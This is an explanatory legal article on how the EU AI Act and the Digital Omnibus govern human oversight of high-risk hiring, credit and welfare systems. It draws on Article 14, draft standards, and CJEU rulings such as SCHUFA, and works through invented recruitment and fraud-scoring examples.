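# Designing human oversight and human-AI collaboration for AI systems that affect fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

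## The AI Act's rules for systems that affect fundamental rights

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag benefit claims or help to examine asylum applications. Article 14 requires human oversight, which means that providers must build these systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

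The European Commission argues in its overview *AI Act* that such rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular prediction. This makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant has been unfairly disadvantaged, and older legislation gives only partial protection.

### Fundamental rights, and how an output can touch them

In the AI Act, fundamental rights are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016). They are harder to set aside than ordinary entitlements because Article 52 of the Charter requires any limit on them to have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and leave the essence of the right intact. Under Article 51, the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. It does not list private employers or banks, so their duties come largely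 from ordinary legislation such as the AI Act.

An AI system's output (a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or text) can touch these rights in quite different ways. Five invented cases:

- Non-discrimination (Article 21). A CV-ranking system learns from ten years of hiring in which most recruits were men, and it places equally qualified women lower.
- Privacy and personal data (Articles 7 and 8). A model infers from a claimant's spending that she is pregnant, and her caseworker sees the inference on a screen.
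- Social assistance (Article 34). A mistaken fraud flag holds up the payment that a family needs for rent.
- Liberty (Article 6). A re-offending score puts a detainee in the top band, and a judge who would have released him keeps him in custody.
- Effective remedy (Article 47). A rejected applicant suspects discrimination, but nobody at the company can explain her ranking. She has a right to go to court and very little to bring there.

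The pregnancy case is close to a general warning from FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, that AI may reveal private information and further disadvantage vulnerable groups. In several of the cases, a person still makes the decision, and the harm arises because that person acts on the system's output. This is decision support, the usual setting for human oversight.

### The four parties

Article 3 of the Act defines the provider and the deployer (consolidated version, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a CV filter to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the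 chain is the deployer. The recruiter whom the chain assigns to monitor the filter and step in when needed is the overseer, which is not a term from the Act. The applicant is the affected person. Article 3 does not define affected persons, but Article 2 brings those in the Union within the Act's scope.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a welfare office commissions a fraud-detection model and puts it into service under its own name. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union when their system's output is used inside it.

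The chain can also be longer than four links. *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, describes a credit agency that runs a scoring system and passes the scores to other companies, which then decide on loans or housing. The system is still high-risk even though one organisation deploys it and another relies on the score. The employee reviewing an application may therefore work for a company that has had no direct contact with the system.

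### Risk classes and the eight areas of Annex III

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk systems are the second level. The third level carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and synthetic images or text must carry a machine-readable mark. All other systems count as minimal risk.

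The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, and most of the systems that matter for fundamental rights fall under it. The extent of the harm to Charter rights is especially important in the classification, according to *Recital 48* of the Act (recitals are the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation). The table condenses the list from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

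| Area | Typical uses on the list |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification of people, sorting them by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks |
| 3. Education | Admission, grading, assigning a level of education, detecting cheating |
| 4. Employment | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers |
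| 5. Essential services | Public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, profiling, risk of offending or of becoming a victim |
| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | Risk assessment of travellers, examining visa and asylum applications |
| 8. Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing votes |

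Similar systems can fall under different rules. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling, but a police risk assessment that does not rest solely on profiling is high-risk and lawful under conditions. The entry on public benefits covers a welfare office's system for detecting benefit fraud, while the entry on creditworthiness excludes a bank's system for detecting financial fraud. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* helps to explain the stricter treatment of welfare, since people who apply for these benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority.

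Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the provider's advertising, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as Legal 500 reports them, a disclaimer in the terms of use does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its marketing promotes a high-risk use. Having a human in the decision process also does not exempt a system by itself, though Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. Human oversight is a requirement for systems that are classified as high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft on 20 November 2026.

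### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system examines applications for sickness benefit and flags those with signs of fraud, and a human case handler then investigates each flagged application. The Commission treats the system as high-risk even though the human decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can already lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

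In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 200 of the applications are fraudulent. The system gives each application a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to past fraud. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags an application. With the threshold at 70, the system flags 600 applications, of which 150 are fraudulent and 450 are honest. The 450 honest applications it flags are false positives, and the 50 fraudulent applications it misses are false negatives.

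If the welfare office raises the threshold to 90, the system flags only 160 applications, 80 fraudulent and 80 honest. False positives fall from 450 to 80, and false negatives rise from 50 to 120. The model is unchanged, but the office has shifted part of the burden of error from honest claimants to public funds. How far it should do so is a policy question that cannot be resolved by measuring accuracy.

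At a threshold of 70, three out of four flagged applicants are honest, so a case handler who reads a flag as probable guilt will usually be wrong. Because the handler sees only the 600 flagged files, careful review can clear the false positives among them but cannot find any of the 50 unflagged frauds.

Totals can also hide discrimination. Suppose 1,400 of the 9,800 honest applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 210 of the 450 false positives come from this group. An honest applicant from the minority then has a 15% chance of being flagged, against about 3% for other honest applicants, at the same threshold. The European Union had this sort of problem in mind when it widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. Recital 9 of the Omnibus warns that biased risk-scoring tools can effectively shut certain groups out of public services.

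### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, which providers need in order to show compliance, and the slow creation of national authorities.

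| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, including transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
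| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Final date for AI in certain large EU databases |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the design requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86, on explanations for affected persons, is in a different chapter and, going by the text, has applied since 2 August 2026.

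Under Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market or went into service before the relevant start date is subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, according to the consolidated text as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The later date of 31 December 2030 applies only to AI components of the large-scale EU information systems in Annex X, although some coverage has applied it to public authorities in general. The bans in Article 5 apply to old and new systems alike.

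The exemption for systems already in use is broad. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, it applies to a type and model of system. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV filter in November 2027, it may keep selling copies after the deadline without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

### The dispute over the delay

Critics in the European Parliament and in campaign groups predicted this before the Omnibus became law. In April, Soares (2026) collected their objections in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it created an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market, since those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a recruitment system that reaches the market before 2 December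 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

The critics are right about the text, but the exemption predates the delay. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together, and the old version already exempted systems from before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave Annex III systems sixteen more months in which to qualify. It did not change the 2030 date for public authorities, so the gap that worries the critics is mainly in private-sector hiring, credit and insurance. EU data protection law still applies to those systems.

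The size of the gap will depend on how long companies can leave a product unchanged. Legal 500 reminds companies considering an early launch that a later significant change brings the system within the Act. The exemption may not last long for a product that its provider rebuilds every few months, but it could last much longer for a credit-scoring model that a bank keeps stable for years. It is also unclear which changes count as significant. Article 3's closest defined term is "substantial modification", and that definition compares a change with what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements). A system launched before the deadline may never have had this assessment.

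In contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Her description of the changes is a little harsh. Smaller companies may now supply simpler technical documentation, and employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures that support it. The Commission must also specify where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that the Act's own requirements, including human oversight, can be set aside. But this last change covers only AI in regulated products. Her complaint is stronger for the hiring, credit and welfare systems in Annex III, where the main change is the date the rules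 start to apply.

Even with the extra time, the standards may not be ready when the duties begin. According to recital 40 of the Omnibus, the Commission should make sure that standards and guidance are ready "in due time", but a recital imposes no obligation. The new start dates are fixed, so the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

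## What Article 14 requires of design and staffing

When the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, two provisions will govern human oversight of a hiring or welfare system. Article 14 covers how the provider builds the system, and Article 26(2) covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee it. Neither sets a measurable level of oversight. A European standard, still a draft, should eventually add that detail.

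### The first three paragraphs of Article 14

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", with appropriate interface tools. For example, a software company that sells a CV filter must deliver something recruiters can supervise, but paragraph 1 does not make the company answerable for a recruiter who fails to supervise it. Because the duty covers the whole period of use, a thorough check before launch does not satisfy it.

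Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other design requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight does not replace those requirements, so the provider of a CV filter cannot leave biased training data unaddressed and rely on recruiters to correct the rankings.

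Paragraph 2 also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, the provider may intend the ranking only as an order for reading applications, but busy recruiters may well read the first twenty and stop, in effect rejecting the rest unread. The oversight measures have to account for this.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The paragraph does not mention autonomy, although many scholars defend human oversight as a way to protect it. A recruiter who signs every rejection and never catches a mistake does very little to reduce those risks.

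Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In a hiring system, for example, the provider could build in a lock that holds rejection emails until a recruiter confirms them, or specify that a second recruiter review a sample of rejected applications each week. The provider must identify both types of measure before the product reaches the market, so it chooses the deployer's measures without having seen the deployer's workplace. Paragraph 3 allows "either one or both" types and gives no priority to built-in measures, but a provider that left all oversight to deployers would have trouble showing that it had met the design duty in paragraph 1.

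### Five abilities, applied to a recruitment tool

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a supermarket chain has 400 applicants for store manager jobs. Its CV filter scores them from 0 to 100 and proposes the top 40 for interview. Each of the following features would be one way to enable overseers to do one of the five things, though Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of these features.

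- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The filter has a page on its known weaknesses, for example that it underrates people who gained their experience abroad. A chart compares this week's scores with last month's. When a third of the applicants suddenly score below 10, the recruiter can see that something is wrong, perhaps a new CV template that the software cannot read.
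- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output without enough scrutiny. After every fifty files, the recruiter sees how often she has departed from the ranking and how long she spent on each file.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Beside a score of 72, the screen explains that the number measures similarity to earlier successful applicants. A recruiter might otherwise take it for a 72% chance that the person will do the job well.
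- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can hide the scores, open any of the 400 files, move the applicant in 212th place onto the interview list, and withdraw a rejection that has already gone out.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A pause button ends the scoring. The remaining applications then wait in a queue for a person, and no rejections go out in the meantime.

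An inspector could check (d) and (e) quickly by testing the controls. The other three depend on what the recruiter understands, so a feature meant to support them can be on the screen and have no effect. This is most obvious with (b), which only requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it.

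Article 13 sets out the information that providers must give deployers, and Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

### Whom the deployer must assign

The deployer chooses who will use these features, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on courts as deployers, starts from this duty. In the supermarket chain, competence would mean that the recruiter can recognise a good store manager's CV and knows what a score is, and training would cover this particular filter. She has authority if she can put the applicant ranked 212th on the interview list without asking her manager, and support if she has time to read the files and someone to call when the scores look odd. Article 26(2) does not quantify any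 of these requirements, for example in hours of training or files per day.

An overseer can have some of these qualities and lack others. *Judges-in-the-loop?* describes how courts may give the oversight role to the judges who use a decision support system. Those judges then decide whether to override, disregard or defer to each output. A judge has the authority to do this, but she also has to be able to tell when a re-offending score is unreliable for a certain type of defendant, which a law degree does not teach. A junior recruiter who has completed the software company's course may have the opposite problem if he has no say over who gets an interview.

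Article 26(2) deals with overseers' competence but not their incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. If the chain pays its recruiters a bonus for every vacancy they fill within a week, even a well-trained recruiter with full authority has a reason to accept the top 40 as they are. A court could perhaps read protection from such pressure into the word "support", but that would be a generous reading.

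### Gaps between provider and deployer

*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) examined what the proposed Act required people to oversee, when they had to do it, and who had to do it. The same questions are useful for the adopted text because they reveal gaps, mostly where the provider's work ends and the deployer's begins.

Article 14 covers both the system's general operation and its output in a particular situation, but it does not require anyone to look at every output. The provider may build an excellent screen for reviewing applicants, but if the chain uses it only for the 40 whom the filter proposes, no one reviews the other 360. The welfare office in the earlier example had the same problem, since its case handlers saw only the flagged files.

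Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, but it does not require them to review a decision before it takes effect. The Act explicitly requires such a review for biometric identification, where two people must check a match before anyone acts on it. A monthly review of a CV filter's past rejections might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14(1), but by then the employer has hired other people, and reversing a rejection does little to help the applicant.

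The most troublesome question is who will do the overseeing. A provider designs for overseers it will never meet. It may design for a trained recruiter who has five minutes for each application, while a retail chain assigns store managers who spend forty seconds on each one between other tasks. If a good applicant is missed, the provider can point to its instructions and the chain to its training certificates, and each can argue that it did its part. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm article published by In Principle, makes the related complaint that the Act is clear about its aims but much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

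The gap widens when another company relies on the output, as with the credit agency that passes its scores to lenders. The agency is the deployer, so it must assign the overseers. But the loan officer who talks to the applicant may be the person best placed to notice that a score is based on somebody else's debts, and she works for the lender. The lender has a duty under Article 26(2) only if it also counts as a deployer, which is doubtful if it only buys scores.

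### The draft standard, prEN 18229-3

Some of these gaps may close when the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, until 31 August 2025 to write a standard that covers every element of Article 14 and, where applicable, contains objectively verifiable criteria. Their joint committee on AI has since produced a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026.

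The German standards institute put this draft on sale on 7 August 2026, almost a year after the deadline (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The full text costs at least €105.20. Only the table of contents is free, and it lists the draft's topics but not its requirements.

The contents list from DIN divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of the words, a recruiter who goes through last month's rejections is doing retrospective review. She may discover that the filter marks down people with career breaks, but too late to help most of them. Alert-triggered intervention would mean that the filter passes certain cases to a person, for example when it cannot read half of a CV. This works only for problems the software can detect, so a wrong score that looks normal does not trigger an alert. Continuous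 monitoring suggests that someone watches while the system runs, which is easier to imagine for a system that follows a stream of events than for a filter that scores 400 CVs in a few seconds.

The draft also has separate headings for the functions disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Article 14 lists "override" alongside "disregard" and "reverse", which suggests a narrower meaning than the everyday one of any human decision that departs from the output. The recruitment tool shows why a designer might want to keep these functions separate. The recruiter can disregard the ranking by reading the CVs and ignoring the scores, which needs no special button. To override it, she must be able to change "reject" to "interview" and have the rest of the software act on the change. Reversal comes after a rejection has taken effect, so the tool must have kept the application and be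 able to restore it, which a product with an override could still be unable to do. A safe state concerns the whole system and all the applications in it.

Several other headings in the draft correspond to the gaps described above, with clauses on reaction time, overload, the review of oversight assignments, and the conditions under which a provider may leave a measure to the deployer. The part on deployer-implemented measures includes a heading called "Limitations on residual risk". Such a limit could stop providers from passing their hardest problems on to customers, but whether it does depends on where the draft sets it. The material on automation bias, including a clause on testing for it, takes up less than a page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification span three.

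The draft is less likely to help with staffing. StandICT.eu's scope summary, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is not specific to any sector, so a provider of recruitment software will still have to work out how the general clauses apply to hiring.

### Presumption of conformity

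Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but they have a strong reason to. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has cited the standard, a system that complies with it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and the European Commission says the burden of proof shifts to them "to disprove conformity". Before citation, the Commission assesses whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law.

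The presumption has limits. A standard may cover a requirement only in part, in which case an annex must list what is missing. According to the Commission's request, the presumption for AI systems also extends only to Articles 9 to 15. It does not cover Article 26(2), so a supermarket chain cannot defend its choice of overseers by pointing out that the filter was built to the standard.

No presumption of conformity seems to exist yet for human oversight. The German enquiry, when outsiders could comment on the draft standard, closed on 7 October 2026. As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result, and the standard does not appear to have been cited in the Official Journal. The only AI Act standard known to have been cited there is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) calls it the first, and the standard gives a presumption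 only for Article 17.

CEN and CENELEC adopted that quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The oversight draft may also be adopted quickly if it gets through its enquiry, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures under which key AI standards can then skip the formal vote. When that happens, comments are left for the next version, so providers could end up following a first edition with known, uncorrected faults.

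Who writes these standards matters because they carry legal weight. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the committee, reports that company representatives dominate the meetings and that civil society is barely present. WITNESS expects the remaining standards by early 2027. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and judged its review of finished standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Price may also become less of an obstacle to reading the standards. The Commission acknowledges in its request that people may apply for access to the adopted standards, and cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice found an overriding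 public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

### What would count as a breach

Some designs would fail Article 14 on any reading. If a CV filter automatically emails rejections to 360 people and no recruiter can see or reverse them, the provider has not enabled anyone to override the system's output. That omission could not be proportionate in hiring, where a wrong output can deprive someone of a job. A chain that assigns oversight to a trainee with no power to change the ranking would breach Article 26(2) just as clearly.

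Suppose a recruiter can accept an AI system's ranking with one click, but must write 200 words and obtain a manager's signature to depart from it. The design arguably satisfies paragraph 4 of Article 14, because she is able to override the output. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 offers better grounds for calling it a breach, because the provider has made oversight possible in a form that few people will use. If her employer added the signature rule, the question becomes whether she really has the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

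The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers some discretion. A filter that runs once a week overnight hardly needs a live monitoring screen, so leaving one out should not be a breach. Leaving out the override would be much harder to justify, because it is cheap to build. Proportionality can also raise the standard, since paragraph 3 ties the measures to risk and autonomy. A filter that rejects people automatically therefore needs stronger safeguards than one that only sorts files for a recruiter who reads them all.

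"Effectively" is harder to assess because Article 14 sets no numerical threshold for it. Suppose 50 of the 360 applicants below the cut are clearly better than some of those above it, and recruiters who use the tool find 5 of them. Oversight has then removed a tenth of the errors. Whether that is enough probably depends on what else the provider could have done. If a simple change, such as showing recruiters a random sample of low-scoring files, would have raised the number to 25, it is difficult to argue that the provider minimised the risk. If no feasible design does better than 5, a breach of Article 14 is harder to establish, but there is also less reason to rely on human oversight to control that risk.

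Authorities will need a way to test whether human oversight meets the requirements of Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A checklist would confirm that the override button exists, but it would take a test with real recruiters to show that they find 5 out of 50 errors.

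The policy brief *Human oversight done right*, written about the proposed Act, called for empirical tests of whether human oversight can prevent harm, since people often cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendations. The adopted Article 14 mentions automation bias but does not itself require such a test. An authority that suspects oversight is failing may still have to run one. Once the Official Journal cites an oversight standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply, and the authority will have to prove that recruiters cannot effectively oversee the filter.

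## When a human reviewer really takes part in the decision

Suppose the supermarket chain could set up its CV filter in two ways. In the first, the filter proposes 40 applicants for interview, and no invitations go out until a recruiter clicks "approve". In the second, the invitations go out at six in the evening unless she stops them. On most days the same 40 people would be invited either way, but the recruiter's role differs. She is usually said to be "in the loop" in the first setup and "on the loop" in the second.

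### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, sometimes for anyone involved in any way with a system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but she can step in to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

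Baum and Laux argue that a person's role changes in kind between approving a system's decisions and having a limited time to veto them, although an influential scale of automation puts approval just one level below the veto. For example, when a recruiter is off sick, nobody on the system's list of applicants is invited that day if the recruiter has to approve the invitations, but everybody is if the recruiter only has a veto.

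Her role also depends on which decision is meant. The recruiter is in the loop for the 40 invitations she approves. If the software rejects the other 360 applicants automatically, she is at best on the loop for those rejections, and only if she can see and reverse them. The chain could truthfully advertise that a human approves every interview, but that approval would not help the 360 rejected applicants.

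People on the loop may watch a system live, review its results periodically, or set limits in advance and revise them later. Baum and Laux treat periodic review as a delayed form of live monitoring if it happens before the decisions take effect, as when a recruiter checks a week's rejections before the software sends them.

Baum and Laux classify legally required human oversight as an on-the-loop role, and add that the person must be prepared and able to reduce risks substantially. This fits most of Article 14, but not its requirement that two people confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. The mismatch barely weakens their distinction, because they do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms. But designers should not conclude from the distinction that an approval step can never be part of oversight.

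### Why neither label shows influence

A recruiter who approves 40 invitations in a minute is in the loop, since none of them could go out without her, but she has probably influenced none of them. A recruiter who has a stop button but never opens the list is on the loop and has no more influence than the first. Baum and Laux accept that a person can be in or on the loop without influencing decisions. Their definitions describe her position in the process, so other evidence is needed to show what she does. A better test of influence is whether some applications would have ended differently if she had not looked at them.

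Even a reviewer who thinks hard about each case may not provide an independent check. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, her sense of which patients are in danger depends on the system's predictions. She can still override an alert, but she is judging the system partly by what she learned from it, and may miss the same patients it misses.

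The difficulty grows when one person has both roles, such as a judge who uses a re-offending score to decide a case and must also oversee the scoring tool. Baum and Laux suggest having a second, independent person look for patterns across many cases. That person might notice that judges follow the score even for a group of defendants for whom it is often wrong, which no single judge is well placed to see.

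Official descriptions of a system rarely settle whether a human reviewer really takes part in the decision. A Dutch city's public algorithm register describes Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility, as support for caseworkers who keep discretion over the final decision. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, mapped the system with eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society. The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including wrongful decisions that claimants could not contest. The study does not measure how often caseworkers depart from Avola, but it shows that outsiders learn little from being told that a caseworker decides.

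### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

EU data protection law dealt with this problem before the AI Act did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

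The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a clerk at the end of an automated process and calling the decision human. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar situation in a case about credit scores.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, arose after a lender refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

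The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell the applicant about the logic behind the score, and the bank generally did not have that information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

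The Court held that the decision was made at scoring, before any human was involved, and did not ask how carefully bank employees read loan applications. This makes the ruling strong against a credit agency but less useful as a general test of human review. It does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, and the Court's concern about circumvention arose from a situation with three parties. If the supermarket chain runs its own CV filter, a court may have to decide directly whether the recruiter is involved enough that a rejection is not solely automated.

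Baum and Laux contrast the wording of Article 22, where the test is whether a human was part of the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, where the test is whether a human could oversee the system effectively. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approval. That is plausible, but an employer has to comply with both laws. If rejections go out by default and a recruiter can only stop them, the design might satisfy Article 14 and still produce solely automated decisions under Article 22. Unless an exception applies, someone would need to decide on the rejections carefully enough that their approval is more than a formality.

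### Human review of airline passenger matches

The CJEU addressed what a reviewer must do in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings. Under an EU directive, national authorities automatically compare these records with databases and preset criteria to find people linked to terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires someone to review every positive match individually by non-automated means, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

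The Court upheld this arrangement in a much narrower form. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria that enable officers to verify a match. Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the ruling aimed at reliable documentation, and that the result of the human review must take precedence over the automated one. The person concerned must also be able to understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. According to the passage reproduced by IEU Monitoring, the authorities may not use machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review.

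These conditions require more than a signature. Written criteria give an officer a much better basis for explaining why a match was wrong than an instruction to "review" it, and a supervisor or judge can compare the explanation with the file. The ruling concerns one directive, so it does not bind an employer that uses a CV filter, but a welfare office that investigates fraud flags could easily apply the same conditions.

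The reviewers in this system have many false matches to correct. The Court recalled a European Commission assessment that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis were false matches, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considers that figure ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable for its purpose, and objects that the Court accepted the analysis on condition of a manual review. At that rate, if 600 passengers are flagged, officers have to clear about 500 of them. Even if they clear every one, officers will have looked into those 500 people because of a mistake.

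### The Article 6(3) exemption

Hiring software, such as a CV filter, remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews its scores, because the review does not change the software's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain in more detail what can take such software out of the high-risk class.

Article 6(3) does exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions:

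- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as giving a caseworker the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim.

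The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it and register the system. The exemption is never available for profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour, so it doesn't cover a filter that scores applicants. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, lists some of the draft's hiring examples. Tools that extract data from CVs or schedule interviews can qualify for the exemption, while tools that rank candidates are high-risk. A tool that writes a job advert from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills may also qualify, but not if it works out the required skills from a general description.

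The type of human involvement can still help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. But if a system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, the European Commission considers its role decisive, even where a person makes the formal decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, when it declined to treat the credit score as a mere preparatory act.

The Commission also explains that "proper" human review under the third condition has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should weigh the system's result together with the considerations behind the original assessment. The system should therefore flag a discrepancy and provide information about it. For example, if a tool flags that an official refused a claim although colleagues had approved similar ones, the reviewer would need to see which earlier cases the tool had compared and how they differed.

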